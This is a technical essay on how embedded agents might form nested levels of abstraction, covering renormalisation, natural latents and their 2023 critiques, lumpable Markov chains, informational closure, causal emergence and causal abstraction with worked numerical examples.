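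An agent can always force its levels to nest by including each rough summary in the finer one. *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision*, a 2026 paper on image compression, does this with captions, so that a picture's description starts with words and ends with pixels. It also points out that the coding theorem for such nested descriptions still holds when each stage has its own measure of error. However, the theorem gives the number of bits needed for a given nested design, and separate descriptions might need fewer.

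One can also measure how far the best summaries are from nesting. *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck* uses I(X; T₁ | T₂), the information about X that a coarse summary T₁ captures and a finer summary T₂ discards. Its small numerical experiments suggest that refinement in the information bottleneck sometimes fails, but often only by a small amount. If that is also true of larger systems, an agent could make its levels nest with little loss.

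### Renormalisation

Physicists use a method called renormalisation to build levels that nest automatically. They often illustrate it with the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which each atom on a grid points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. They divide the grid into blocks of three by three atoms and replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of its atoms do. They can then repeat this step on the resulting smaller grid. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) describes the central idea of renormalisation as finding a simpler model of a system by repeatedly coarsening the microscopic one.

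Each grid is a function of the one before it, so nesting holds by construction. Route independence depends on the rule for combining atoms. Two rounds of majority voting turn a nine-by-nine block into a single arrow, which can point up when only 25 of the 81 atoms do, because it is enough for five of the nine three-by-three blocks to have five "up" atoms each. A single vote over all 81 atoms would make the arrow point down. If the atoms are averaged instead, the order and size of the steps make no difference, as long as the final blocks are the same.

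At each step physicists describe the new grid with the same kind of model and work out how its parameters have changed. Most small details of the original model shrink and soon stop mattering, so magnets that differ greatly in their atomic details can behave alike at large scales. A few details grow, and physicists call those relevant. In the two-dimensional Ising model at the critical temperature, where the magnet is about to lose its magnetisation, each three-by-three blocking makes a weak outside magnetic field about 7.8 times stronger and a small change in temperature three times larger.

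Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, connect this notion of relevance to the information bottleneck. They take a patch V of a system, leave a buffer zone around it, and call everything beyond the buffer the environment E. They then look for the summary H of the patch that minimises

I(V; H) − β I(H; E)

The first term is the size of the summary, and the second is the information it gives about distant parts of the system, weighted by a number β. When β is small, the best summary is empty. As β grows, the best summary includes information about one feature of the patch, then about a second at some higher value, and so on.

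Their main result is that, for a wide enough buffer, the best summary depends on the patch only through the most relevant quantity in the physicists' sense. They prove this for systems with short-range interactions on a cylinder. Each quantity has a number Δ, called its scaling dimension, and on a cylinder of circumference L its influence across a buffer of length b falls by a factor of

e^(−2πΔb/L)

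In the critical Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the magnetisation and 1 for the energy. These factors are about 0.46 and 0.002 when the buffer is as long as the cylinder's circumference, and 0.21 and 0.0000035 when it is twice as long. The magnetisation and the energy behave like bits A and B in the earlier example, where each step multiplied the influence of A by 0.998 and that of B by 0.9.

Gordon and colleagues also predict the value of β at which the summary first tracks anything. For the shorter of the two buffers, the formula gives about 4.8. To test the theory, they solved the bottleneck equations numerically for a critical Ising model on a cylinder three atoms around. The first feature, the magnetisation at the edge of the patch, appeared at almost exactly the predicted value.

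This is a stronger result than the telephone theorem, because it identifies the summary and applies to agents with limited memory. Two agents that can each store only one feature of the patch, and want to predict what lies far beyond it, would both track the magnetisation. But the proof assumes a wide buffer and a system that a particular kind of field theory can describe, such as a magnet at its critical point. It also takes the patch, the buffer and the environment as given. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* notes that most forms of renormalisation need the system's features to be ordered in advance, while the bottleneck needs a relevance variable. "Everything far away" is a fairly neutral choice of relevance variable, though an agent may care more about something nearby.

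Most systems people care about are also unlike critical magnets, which look statistically similar at every scale. A cow, for example, has several characteristic scales, including those of its cells and organs. *Simplex path integral and simplex renormalization group for high-order interactions* (2023) tests a form of renormalisation on four kinds of network. In networks that look at least roughly alike at different scales, coarsening made the description much simpler while keeping a lot of information. It did not always achieve this in ordinary random networks and "small-world" networks, which have a characteristic scale.

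Blocking always produces another level, but that level may not have simple laws of its own. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) cites a 1993 paper, co-written by the physicist Alan Sokal, on cases where no ordinary model with local interactions describes the blocked grid.

### The critiques of 2023

By early 2023, Wentworth had moved from information at a distance to redundant information. He defined this as the information about variables' original values that remains after repeatedly resampling them, each time drawing a new value for one variable given all the others. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* argues that this gives the same abstract information as the telephone theorem, without needing a different summary between each pair of variables. This makes the mathematics tidier, but it removes the different summaries at different distances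 that could have produced levels.

Erik and colleagues object that the theory, as of March 2023, defined all the redundant information at once without dividing it into separate abstractions. They list two other central claims that no theorem supported: that many kinds of mind will learn the same abstractions, and that the abstractions are small compared with the system. Wentworth had described the claim about size as "basically proven", apart from some details. The telephone theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary, since it also holds for a line of players who copy everything perfectly, where the summary is the entire message.

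They also object to the focus on infinite limits. A gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise hides it from anyone in another galaxy. If the theory keeps only the information that survives at an infinite distance, it discards the gear's rotation along with the motion of its atoms. This seems the most serious problem for a hierarchy based on distance, because the useful levels all lie at intermediate distances.

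The objection about the choice of variables resembles the earlier problem of grouping. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that fact is redundant. The pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles contain the same information as the two positions, but only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the fact is no longer redundant.

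Less than two weeks later, Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, published a more critical review. He shared Wentworth's hope and explained it with a particle in a box of gas. Someone who wants to predict the particle's velocity in the distant future can either simulate the whole box exactly or use a bell curve whose width depends on the energy of the gas. Any mind that cannot run the simulation, however intelligent, has to use the bell curve and so needs a concept like energy. Both men hoped that "tree" and "window" are useful for a similar reason.

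Soares did not think Wentworth's mathematics supported this hope. The version of the resampling theorem he examined required infinitely many variables, and he constructed an example in which the finite cases did not approach the infinite result. The theorem therefore had no clear consequence for windows, which are finite in number, though he thought it could probably be repaired. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem about natural latents avoids this problem for a single level, because it covers finitely many variables and gives explicit error bounds.

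Wentworth accepted much of the criticism from Erik and colleagues. He agreed that abstractions exist at finite distances, and that a theory should cover how agents represent them as well as what information they contain. He also conceded that he had been overexcited about the claim that summaries are small. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as though they implied a low-dimensional summary, which he now thought was arguably false in general. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (johnswentworth, May 2023), he proposed a different theorem as a better foundation for the theory.

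He disagreed about the choice of variables. He argued that physical interactions are local, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the universe, and no sensible agent would mix the states of five distant patches of space. Erik and colleagues replied that physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes all of them. Locality rules out many strange groupings, but it doesn't determine how large the patches should be or which of them belong to the same object, such as a cow.

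Whether distant parts of a system usually interact through a few numbers therefore has to be measured. One slide in Wentworth's Topos Institute presentation, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, lists the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure how strongly two sets of variables vary together along each of several independent directions. The first is about 598,000, the second 121 and the third 0.19, so a single number captures nearly all of the linear relation. But Wentworth claims only that one can choose chunks of the world so that the summaries are small, and a different choice might require many more numbers.

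## Whether a level predicts its own future

A summary can contain everything that the parts of a system have in common and still give no information about what the same summary will be a moment later. Suppose a system has two parts, each holding two bits. One bit, S, is the same in both parts. The other is a private coin flip, P₁ in one part and P₂ in the other. At each step both parts get new private bits, and the new shared bit is the exclusive-or of the three old ones, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

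Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ⊕ P₁ ⊕ P₂

The shared bit S is an exact natural latent at every moment, because it can be read from either part and the two parts are independent given S. But P₁ ⊕ P₂ is a fair coin flip, so S changes half the time, and its present value carries 0 bits about its next one. The full state Xₜ determines the next value, so the closure error, I(Xₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ), is 1 bit, the largest possible for a binary variable. Knowing every earlier value of S, or everything about one part, would not improve the prediction.

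A level can also predict its own future perfectly without being a natural latent. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ring of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour is the exclusive-or of its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Whether the number of black cells is odd or even never changes, because each cell counts three times towards the next total. But if there are ten cells and they start as independent coin flips, any nine of them reveal nothing about this parity.

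### Lumpable Markov chains

For a Markov chain, closure corresponds to a property called lumpability. Divide the chain's states into blocks. The chain is lumpable if all the states in a block have the same total probability of moving into any given block C:

Σ P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x′), summing over all y in C, whenever x and x′ are in the same block

The blocks then form a Markov chain of their own, whatever state the system starts in. In the following example, an office printer's states form two blocks, working (idle or printing) and stopped (jammed or out of ink). The table gives the probability of each state an hour later.

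| Now | Idle | Printing | Jammed | Out of ink | Working in total | Stopped in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Printing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Jammed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Out of ink | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The rows differ, but the totals agree within each block, so the only thing you need to know to predict whether the printer will be working is whether it is working now.

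Suppose the printer wears out, and the second row becomes 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The chance of stopping is now 40% when it is printing but still 20% when it is idle, so the blocks are no longer a lumping. In the long run, knowing the exact state as well as the block adds an average of 0.02 bits of information about whether the printer will be working an hour later. The printer's history also starts to matter. A working printer that was stopped an hour ago has a 27% chance of stopping next, compared with 30% for one that was already working, because a printer that has just restarted is more likely to be idle.

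### How closed levels combine

Lumpings compose, meaning that if a chain lumps into a level Y, and Y lumps into a level Z, then the original chain also lumps into Z. Any block C of Z is made up of blocks of Y, so the probability of moving into C is the sum of the probabilities of moving into those blocks. This sum depends only on the current block of Y, because Y is a lumping of the original chain. It is the same for every block of Y within a given block of Z, because Z is a lumping of Y.

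Two agents may also find different lumpings, Y and Y′, neither of which is a function of the other. The most detailed level that both can compute is the finest common coarsening of Y and Y′. Two states are in the same block of this coarsening if a series of states links them, with each state sharing a block of Y or Y′ with the next.

This level is closed too. Each of its blocks, C, is a union of blocks of Y, so all the states in one block of Y have the same probability of moving into C. C is also a union of blocks of Y′, so the same is true of states that share a block of Y′. The probability therefore stays the same at every link in the series, so it is the same for all the states in a block of the common coarsening.

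The level that records both Y and Y′, called their common refinement, need not be closed. Suppose that each of two lamps is on or off at random every second, and that a hidden switch, which also resets at random every second, determines whether the lamps will match in the next second. Each lamp by itself is closed, because its next state is unpredictable even from the full state. But predicting whether the lamps will match requires seeing the switch, so the pair has a closure error of 1 bit. The same problem arises when the lamps are partly predictable, for example if each lamp changes only one second in ten and the switch determines whether they can change only together or only separately.

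Rosas and colleagues state that the closed levels of a system form a sublattice of all its coarse-grainings. For this to be true, common refinements of closed levels must also be closed, and the lamps are a counterexample. The paper's proof shows only that the closed levels have an ordering with a most detailed and a least detailed level.

A weaker claim is true for any system with finitely many states. Among the closed levels that determine both lamps, there is a unique least detailed one, the finest common coarsening of those levels. In this example, it must include the switch, so it is the full state.

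Two agents with closed levels thus always have a closed level that both can compute, although it may be a constant, as it is for the colour and letter of the gear's top tooth. Pooling their knowledge does not always produce a closed level. It does for the gear, where colour and letter together give the exact tooth, but not for the lamps.

### Nearly separate modules

Exact lumpings are rare. In 1961 Herbert Simon and Albert Ando studied systems that come close, which they called nearly decomposable. Such a system consists of modules whose parts interact strongly with each other and only weakly with parts of other modules. They proved that, if the links between modules are weak enough, each module first settles into an internal equilibrium almost as though it were alone. The modules then slowly influence each other while the proportions inside each stay nearly fixed, so one variable per module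 is enough to describe the changes.

Simon's 1962 example is a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles. The outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions between cubicles insulate badly. The temperature evens out within each room in hours and between rooms in days.

We can calculate the error in bits for a cat wandering through such a building. The building has two rooms with two cubicles each. Every minute, the cat moves to the other cubicle in its room with probability 0.25. A door connects one cubicle in the first room to one in the second, and a cat in either of these goes through the door with probability 0.002. The rooms are not an exact lumping, because the cat can leave a room only from the cubicle with the door.

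| Time ahead | Information from the present room about the future room | Extra information from the cubicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.989 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 1 hour | 0.687 bits | 0.00004 bits |
| 1 day | 0.002 bits | almost none |

The cubicle adds little because the cat's position within the room soon becomes random. Any difference in the odds between a room's two cubicles halves about every minute, while the difference between the rooms takes nearly six hours to halve. After an hour, the starting cubicle still matters slightly, but only because a cat that began beside the door was a little more likely to go through it in the first few minutes. The room is therefore a good level for predictions from a few minutes to several hours ahead, but after a day even the starting room barely helps. If the cat used the door ten times as often, the error in predicting one minute ahead would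 rise to 0.01 bits, and the difference between the rooms would halve in about 36 minutes.

Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable at several levels at once, like cubicles within rooms within buildings, with weaker links and slower changes at each step up. He thought evolution would favour such systems because they can form from smaller parts that are already stable. This gives an embedded agent some reason to expect closed levels in nature, but the argument depends on clear gaps between link strengths. If links of every strength were equally common, no timescale would separate one level from the next, as with the hundred bits in the previous section that faded one after another.

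### Levels as software

Rosas and colleagues compare a closed level to software, which follows its own rules regardless of what the electrons in the transistors are doing. Their **informational closure** requires that, once the level's own history is known, the full system's history add nothing to predictions of the level's future.

The two halves of the six-toothed gear pass this test, although they failed the test that used only the present. Knowing which half was at the top at each of the last three steps is enough to work out which tooth is there now. But an agent that keeps this record has to distinguish six cases, the same number as if it tracked the teeth directly.

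Computational mechanics, a theory developed by the physicist James Crutchfield, reveals such hidden memory requirements. It groups together all the histories that lead to the same predictions. These groups and the probabilities of moving between them form the **ε-machine** of a process, the smallest model that predicts as well as the entire history does. The ε-machine has six states for the exact tooth, six for the halves and two for the colour.

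Rosas and colleagues then define two more kinds of closure. The first is **causal closure**. They group the full system's histories by what those histories predict about the level's future, and group the level's own histories the same way. The level is causally closed if the two groupings match. They prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure. Despite its name, causal closure guarantees nothing about interventions unless one observes the whole system and intervening leaves the system's probabilities unchanged.

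A level has **computational closure** if one can get its ε-machine by merging states in the full system's ε-machine. A scientist could then derive the theory of the higher level by simplifying the theory of the lower one. For levels that depend only on the system's present state, informational closure implies computational closure.

The converse fails for the shared bit S. Its history is a series of fair coin flips, so its ε-machine has only one state, and merging all the states of any other machine gives that same one-state machine. S is therefore computationally closed, even though the full state would predict it perfectly. Rosas and colleagues give a four-state chain with the same property. They call such chains weakly lumpable, because the blocks form a Markov chain for some starting distributions but not for all. An agent that wants its higher levels to predict well needs more than computational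 closure.

ε-machines mainly help identify levels that are closed but useless. A stream of coin flips that affects nothing else is informationally closed, but its ε-machine has only one state, like a constant's. Two exact copies of a process have the same ε-machine. Rosas and colleagues therefore suggest ordering levels by their ε-machines, so that two levels with the same machine count as one.

Their worked examples include the Ehrenfest model, in which n molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability q. If there are k molecules in the left chamber, k falls by one with probability qk/n and rises by one with probability q(n − k)/n. These probabilities depend only on k, not on which molecules are in the left chamber, so the count is closed. For 40 molecules, the count replaces about a trillion states with 41.

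In another example, a walker moves at random through a network of communities, where all links within communities have one strength and all links between them have another. Unlike the rooms in the cat's building, these communities are exactly closed, however strong the links between them, because the walker is equally likely to leave a community from any of its nodes. If two communities have 10 nodes each and three have 20, the size of the walker's current community is also a closed level, so the 80 nodes lump into five communities, which lump into two sizes.

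A third example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron switches on or off depending on a weighted sum of the neurons' states. If the weights store a set of patterns in the standard way, the network's state affects each sum only through how well it matches each pattern. The current match scores determine the later ones, so one can predict which memory the network will retrieve without following single neurons.

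### Closed levels from symmetry

In the Ehrenfest model, swapping the labels of two molecules leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, derives closed levels from symmetries of this kind. If a set of relabellings of the states preserves the transition probabilities, grouping the states that those relabellings can turn into one another gives a lumping. Allowing fewer relabellings gives a more detailed lumping, so the levels nest. For example, letting all the molecules swap labels gives the total count in each chamber, while letting them swap only within fixed groups gives a separate count for each group.

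Such levels can make an impractical calculation fast. An observer who gets a noisy reading of each molecule's location could track the probability of every possible arrangement. For 40 molecules, Rosas estimates that one update would take about 14 days on a computer that does 10¹⁸ operations per second. Updating the probabilities of the 41 possible counts instead would take a few femtoseconds. The observer would lose some accuracy, because the total of the readings contains less information about the count than the separate readings do.

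Rosas also trained Hopfield networks of 20 by 20 neurons on the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Levels that ignored some or all of these rotations and reflections predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings with the same number of values.

Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. The original printer has a closed level, although no relabelling of its four states preserves all the probabilities. The argument is also most useful for interchangeable parts, like the molecules of a gas. It is less useful for the cells of a cow, which differ in ways that affect what the cow does next.

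### Causal contributions at several scales

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, objects that closure only establishes that a level is a valid description, not that it contributes anything to how the system works. He first discards levels whose predictions depart from those of the full system within five steps. He then scores the rest by how reliably each state determines the next and how uniquely each outcome points back to its cause. If all n states of a level are equally likely to begin with, one version of the score is

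CP = I(Yₜ; Yₜ₊₁) / log₂ n

A deterministic system scores 1 if no two of its states have the same successor. A level's causal contribution is its score minus the score of the level below.

By this measure, the colour of the gear's top tooth adds nothing, because the exact tooth already scores 1. But consider a system, similar to one of Hoel's, that has eight states in two blocks of four and moves at each step to a random state in its current block. The full description scores 1/3 and the two blocks score 1. Both carry 1 bit about the future, but the maximum possible is 3 bits for the full description and 1 bit for the blocks. Under Hoel's earlier theory, published with two co-authors in 2013, the blocks would show no gain, because that theory used the number of bits directly.

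The gain therefore does not improve prediction. Hoel would reply that causation is different from prediction. Many arrangements of the particles in a room can make a thermostat read 20°C, so the reading requires that temperature but no particular arrangement. This is a good reason to prefer temperature in an explanation, but it gives an agent no new information about the thermostat.

The revised theory also allows several scales to contribute, not just one. Hoel calculates the gain at each step along a path of closed levels, each coarser than the last, and uses the entropy of these gains to measure how evenly they are spread. The entropy is 2.07 bits for a system with structure at intermediate scales and 1.67 bits for a similar system without it.

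However, the contributions depend on the path. In the eight-state system, if an agent alternates between the two blocks as it merges states, every step raises the score. If it merges all of one block first, the step that completes that block lowers the score by 0.04, even though both paths end with the same two blocks. Hoel's path-based contributions therefore fail a version of route independence. Hoel acknowledges the restriction to a single path, and *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the theory to all of a system's scales at once, finding that usually only a small fraction of the possible scales contribute.

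Some evidence from biology supports the earlier version. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), a study of protein networks in over 1,800 species generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. But the review also quotes the criticism that the theory needs a strategy for grouping states before it can be applied.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that existing criteria for emergence can rank the same system differently. The gear's colour, for example, has perfect closure but no causal contribution in Hoel's sense. An embedded agent needs closure because it has to predict at a higher level without computing the one below. Hoel's score might help it choose between closed levels.

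### What natural latents need for closure

Wentworth and Lorell come closest to closure with the Markov chain described earlier. Its natural latent is the only part of the state that survives a long period of scrambling. This latent predicts its own future over that period, but only because it stays the same. A description of storms or animals needs variables that change in predictable ways.

Grouping the system into parts at a single moment gives a more general condition. Let Λ be an exact natural latent over two parts, X₁ and X₂, and let Λ′ be the corresponding latent one step later. Then Λ is closed if and only if each part alone predicts Λ′ as well as both parts together do.

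The proof uses the forecast, meaning the probability of each value of Λ′ given the full state. If each part alone predicts Λ′ as well as both together, either part is enough to compute the forecast, so the forecast is redundant. Λ is a mediator, and a mediator determines every redundant variable, so Λ determines the forecast. Conversely, if Λ is closed, the forecast depends only on Λ, which either part determines, so each part alone predicts as well as both.

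The condition also tolerates small errors. For any Λ that is a function of the two parts,

I(X₁, X₂; Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(X₂; Λ′ | X₁) + I(X₁; Λ′ | X₂)

The closure error is at most the mediation error plus the information about Λ′ that each part adds to the other. For the shared bit S, each part adds a full bit. A more realistic example of failure is a box of explosive gas with a lit fuse in one corner. The temperature can be an excellent natural latent over chunks of the gas, but the temperature a minute later depends on the length of the fuse, which only one chunk reveals.

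An agent can repair such a latent by adding detail. It first groups the states into one block for each value of the latent, then splits any block whose states have different probabilities of moving into some other block. It repeats the splitting until no block needs it. The result is the least detailed closed level that determines the latent. For S, the procedure adds the bit P₁ ⊕ P₂, giving a level of 2 bits, compared with 3 for the full state.

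The added bit can't be determined from either part alone, so the repaired level is no longer a natural latent. But two agents who agree on the original latent and on the transition probabilities will still add the same detail, because the least detailed closed level is unique. Their agreement about the added bit comes from the shared dynamics, not from redundancy.

Exact repair can be wasteful, though. For the worn printer, the procedure first separates idle from printing, then jammed from out of ink. This restores the full state to remove an error of only 0.02 bits. An agent that tolerates small errors can stop earlier, but agents with different tolerances may reach different levels. The procedure also requires the transition probabilities of the full system, which an embedded agent seldom has.

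## Whether interventions agree across levels

Closure concerns how a system runs by itself, but an agent also needs to know what will happen when the agent intervenes. A closed level may not help with that, as in the case of the gear's lever.

Total cholesterol is the standard example of the problem. Researchers once thought it was an important factor in heart disease and put patients on diets to raise or lower it. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount that some experiments found more heart disease with higher cholesterol and others found less. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. The paper cites a consensus that LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on that risk.

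*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) illustrates this with a numerical example. LDL and HDL are each either 0 or 1, and the probability of heart disease is 0.9 if only LDL is 1 and 0.1 if only HDL is 1. Among people whose total cholesterol (LDL + HDL) is 1, if a fraction q have that total because of LDL, the average risk is 0.1 + 0.8q. In a population where q is always 0.75, a total of 1 reliably indicates a risk of 0.7. But setting the total to 1 could lead to any risk from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the diet.

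### Structural causal models

A structural causal model gives each variable an equation that determines its value from other variables and from background variables set outside the model. A probability distribution over the background variables determines the probabilities of everything else. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x.

In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, a room with two light bulbs and a window is light if either bulb is on or there is daylight. Each of the three has probability 1/2, so the room is light with probability 7/8, or 3/4 if someone removes one bulb. If a sensor that detects the light reads "dark", both bulbs must be off. Covering the sensor also makes it read "dark", but each bulb is still on with probability 1/2. The equations distinguish these two cases, while a joint probability distribution describes only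 the first.

Their models also include a list of allowed interventions. In this room, one can remove the bulbs but can't do anything about the daylight.

### Exact transformations

Suppose we have a low-level model of X and a high-level model of Y. Let τ be a function that turns each low-level state into a high-level one, and let ω match each allowed low-level intervention i with a high-level one. The high-level model is an **exact transformation** of the low-level model if

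τ(P(X | do(i))) = P(Y | do(ω(i))) for every allowed i

This test extends the earlier test of intervention consistency to uncertain outcomes. The function τ maps each low-level state to its high-level summary, and ω maps each low-level intervention to the matching high-level one. Total cholesterol fails the test if both diets are allowed as interventions and ω maps each of them to setting the total to 1.

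Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart. The function ω must also preserve order, so if one low-level intervention consists of another plus some further settings, the same must be true of their high-level counterparts.

The order condition excludes some high-level models that match all the probabilities. Suppose X₂ = −X₁, and the higher level records only their sum. The sum is always zero without intervention, and it varies with X₁ if someone sets X₂ to zero. A high-level model whose sum varies by itself can match both cases, but only if no intervention at the low level corresponds to holding the sum at zero at the high level, and setting X₂ to zero corresponds to no high-level intervention. The order condition requires that adding a low-level intervention never removes a high-level one, and here setting X₂ to zero removes the intervention that holds the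 sum at zero.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that several common simplifications are exact. One can leave out variables that affect nothing else in the model and, if the model has no causal loops, variables that nobody intervenes on. One can also replace n causes and m effects with their two averages if the system is linear and each cause has the same total effect, a, on all the effects together. The average effect is then an/m times the average cause, plus noise. (The paper omits the factor n.) LDL and HDL cholesterol violate this condition because they have opposite effects. The result also requires every intervention on the causes to set all of them at once. If an intervention sets only one, the average still varies with the others, so the intervention has no counterpart at the higher level.

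Exact transformations compose. If τ₁ and ω₁ lead from X to Y, and τ₂ and ω₂ lead from Y to Z, then

τ₂(τ₁(P(X | do(i)))) = τ₂(P(Y | do(ω₁(i)))) = P(Z | do(ω₂(ω₁(i))))

An agent that has checked cells against molecules and organs against cells therefore doesn't need to check organs against molecules. This works for any number of levels, as long as each step starts from the model and allowed interventions that the previous step ended with.

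### Why the definition had to be stricter

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that exact transformations can link unrelated models. If any two models are each restricted to a single background state, and the only allowed intervention is doing nothing, then each model has only one outcome. A function that maps every state of one model to the other model's outcome then satisfies the definition. They therefore define a **uniform transformation**, which has to work for every probability distribution over the low-level background variables, and prove that uniform transformations also compose.

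This requirement is still too weak. In one model, X₂ copies X₁, and the only allowed interventions set X₁. In another, X₁ and X₂ are unrelated, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. Every allowed intervention leaves the two variables equal, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though X₁ affects X₂ in only one of them. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar case in which removing a causal link from the high-level model leaves the transformation exact.

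The trouble in the first example comes from choosing ω freely. Beckers and Halpern's next definition, **τ-abstraction**, derives ω from τ. A low-level intervention matches a high-level one if τ maps the states that remain possible under the low-level intervention onto exactly those that remain possible under the high-level one. Every high-level state must also correspond to some low-level state.

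A **strong** abstraction goes further, allowing every intervention at the higher level and every matched one at the lower level. Some sensible summaries fail this test. For example, suppose the low-level variables are an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level ones are its kinetic and potential energy. Any combination of energies is still possible after the mass is set, so by the rule above, setting the mass counts as doing nothing at the higher level. But doubling the mass doubles both energies. The summary works if interventions set velocity, height and mass together, but not if they can set the mass alone.

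The strictest version, **constructive abstraction**, also divides the low-level variables into separate groups and computes each high-level variable from its own group. Beckers and Halpern expected this version to be the most useful in practice. They conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, under a few minor conditions they did not specify. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture needs conditions that exclude them.

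### Errors over several levels

Few summaries are exact, so an agent needs to know how their errors accumulate. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure, can be misleading for this purpose.

Rischel and Weichwald give an example in which two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. One simplification ignores the second air conditioner, and a further one ignores the first as well. With both machines at their highest setting, the divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value on the scale, while the final model gives about 1%. (The paper says 0.01%, which doesn't fit its own formulas.) Rischel and Weichwald prove that two steps with arbitrarily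 small divergences can have an arbitrarily large divergence when combined.

Their alternative uses an **intervention kernel**, which gives a probability for each low-level act that could implement a given high-level intervention. For cholesterol, the kernel could be the proportions in which doctors prescribe the two diets.

To measure the error, the agent compares the distribution that the high-level model predicts for an intervention with the one produced by choosing a low-level act according to the kernel, running the low-level model, and summarising the result. The distance between the two distributions is the square root of their Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin decides which distribution to draw a sample from, this divergence is the mutual information between the coin and the sample. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The error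 of the whole transformation is the largest distance for any high-level intervention, including doing nothing.

Suppose a model of cholesterol assumes that doctors prescribe the two diets equally often. If they do, the model correctly predicts a 50% risk when the total is set to 1. If a clinic prescribes only the diet that raises LDL, the risk is 90%, and the distance between the predicted and actual outcomes is about 0.38. If one clinic prescribes only that diet and another prescribes only the other, the distance between their outcomes is about 0.73, although both can describe their treatment as setting the total to 1. The kernel makes the assumption about prescriptions explicit but does not remove the ambiguity.

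Rischel and Weichwald prove that, if f and g are successive transformations,

error(f then g) ≤ error(f) + error(g)

The proof replaces the low-level model with the middle one, then the middle one with the high-level one. Choosing interventions from the kernel and summarising the results can't increase the distance between two distributions, so each replacement adds at most its own error. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the sum of the two.

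For the air conditioners, the errors of the two steps are 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37. These figures use natural logarithms, so the maximum is 0.83 instead of 1. If there are ten levels with an error of 0.02 at each step, the combined error from bottom to top can't exceed 0.2.

The same reasoning applies to the gap between a model and reality. If a low-level model has passed experimental tests, a higher-level model's distance from reality is at most the low-level model's distance plus the error of the transformation between them. An agent could therefore judge the higher-level model without repeating every experiment, as long as both models refer to the same physical measurements and actions.

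Whether errors add across levels depends on the choice of distance. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses a measure that requires deciding in advance how far apart any two outcomes are. Rischel and Weichwald object that this means judging the importance of high-level variables before knowing whether those variables are any good. They add that errors still compose with such a measure if no summary function increases the distance between outcomes.

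### Causal order between a whole and its parts

In all these definitions, each level has its own causal model, and the functions between levels are separate from the models. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show in *Factored space models* why a single causal graph covering all levels generally fails when some variables are functions of others.

A slightly noisy thermometer responds to the average energy of the molecules in a gas. Once the average is known, the individual energies give no further information about the reading, and the average adds nothing once the individual energies are known. By the rules for reading causal graphs, a graph that showed both of these independences would also imply that the reading was independent of the gas. So no causal graph can correctly represent both independences and the reading's dependence on the gas.

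In a **factored space**, every variable is instead a function of independent sources of randomness, called factors. The **history** of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable is before another if its history is contained in the other's. In the gas, let each molecule's energy be a factor and the thermometer's noise another. The average energy and the full list of energies have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other. Both are strictly before the thermometer reading, whose history also includes the noise.

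Two variables are **structurally independent** if their histories share no factors. Conditioning on a third variable adds to a history any factors that the condition links to those already in it. For instance, two coin flips are separate factors, but given that they match, the history of either flip includes both.

The main theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are statistically independent given Z under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. It generalises the corresponding theorem for causal graphs to variables that are functions of one another. It also distinguishes structural independence from independence that holds only for particular probabilities. For example, the first of two fair coin flips is statistically independent of their exclusive-or, but not structurally independent, because both variables depend on the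 first flip. They become statistically dependent if the second coin is slightly biased.

The theorem takes the factors as given, but the same probabilities can fit more than one set of factors. One could treat the six teeth of the gear as a single factor, in which case colour and letter have the same history. Because each tooth has its own combination of colour and letter, one could also treat colour and letter as two factors, in which case neither comes before the other. Two agents who agree on all the probabilities may therefore disagree about causal order.

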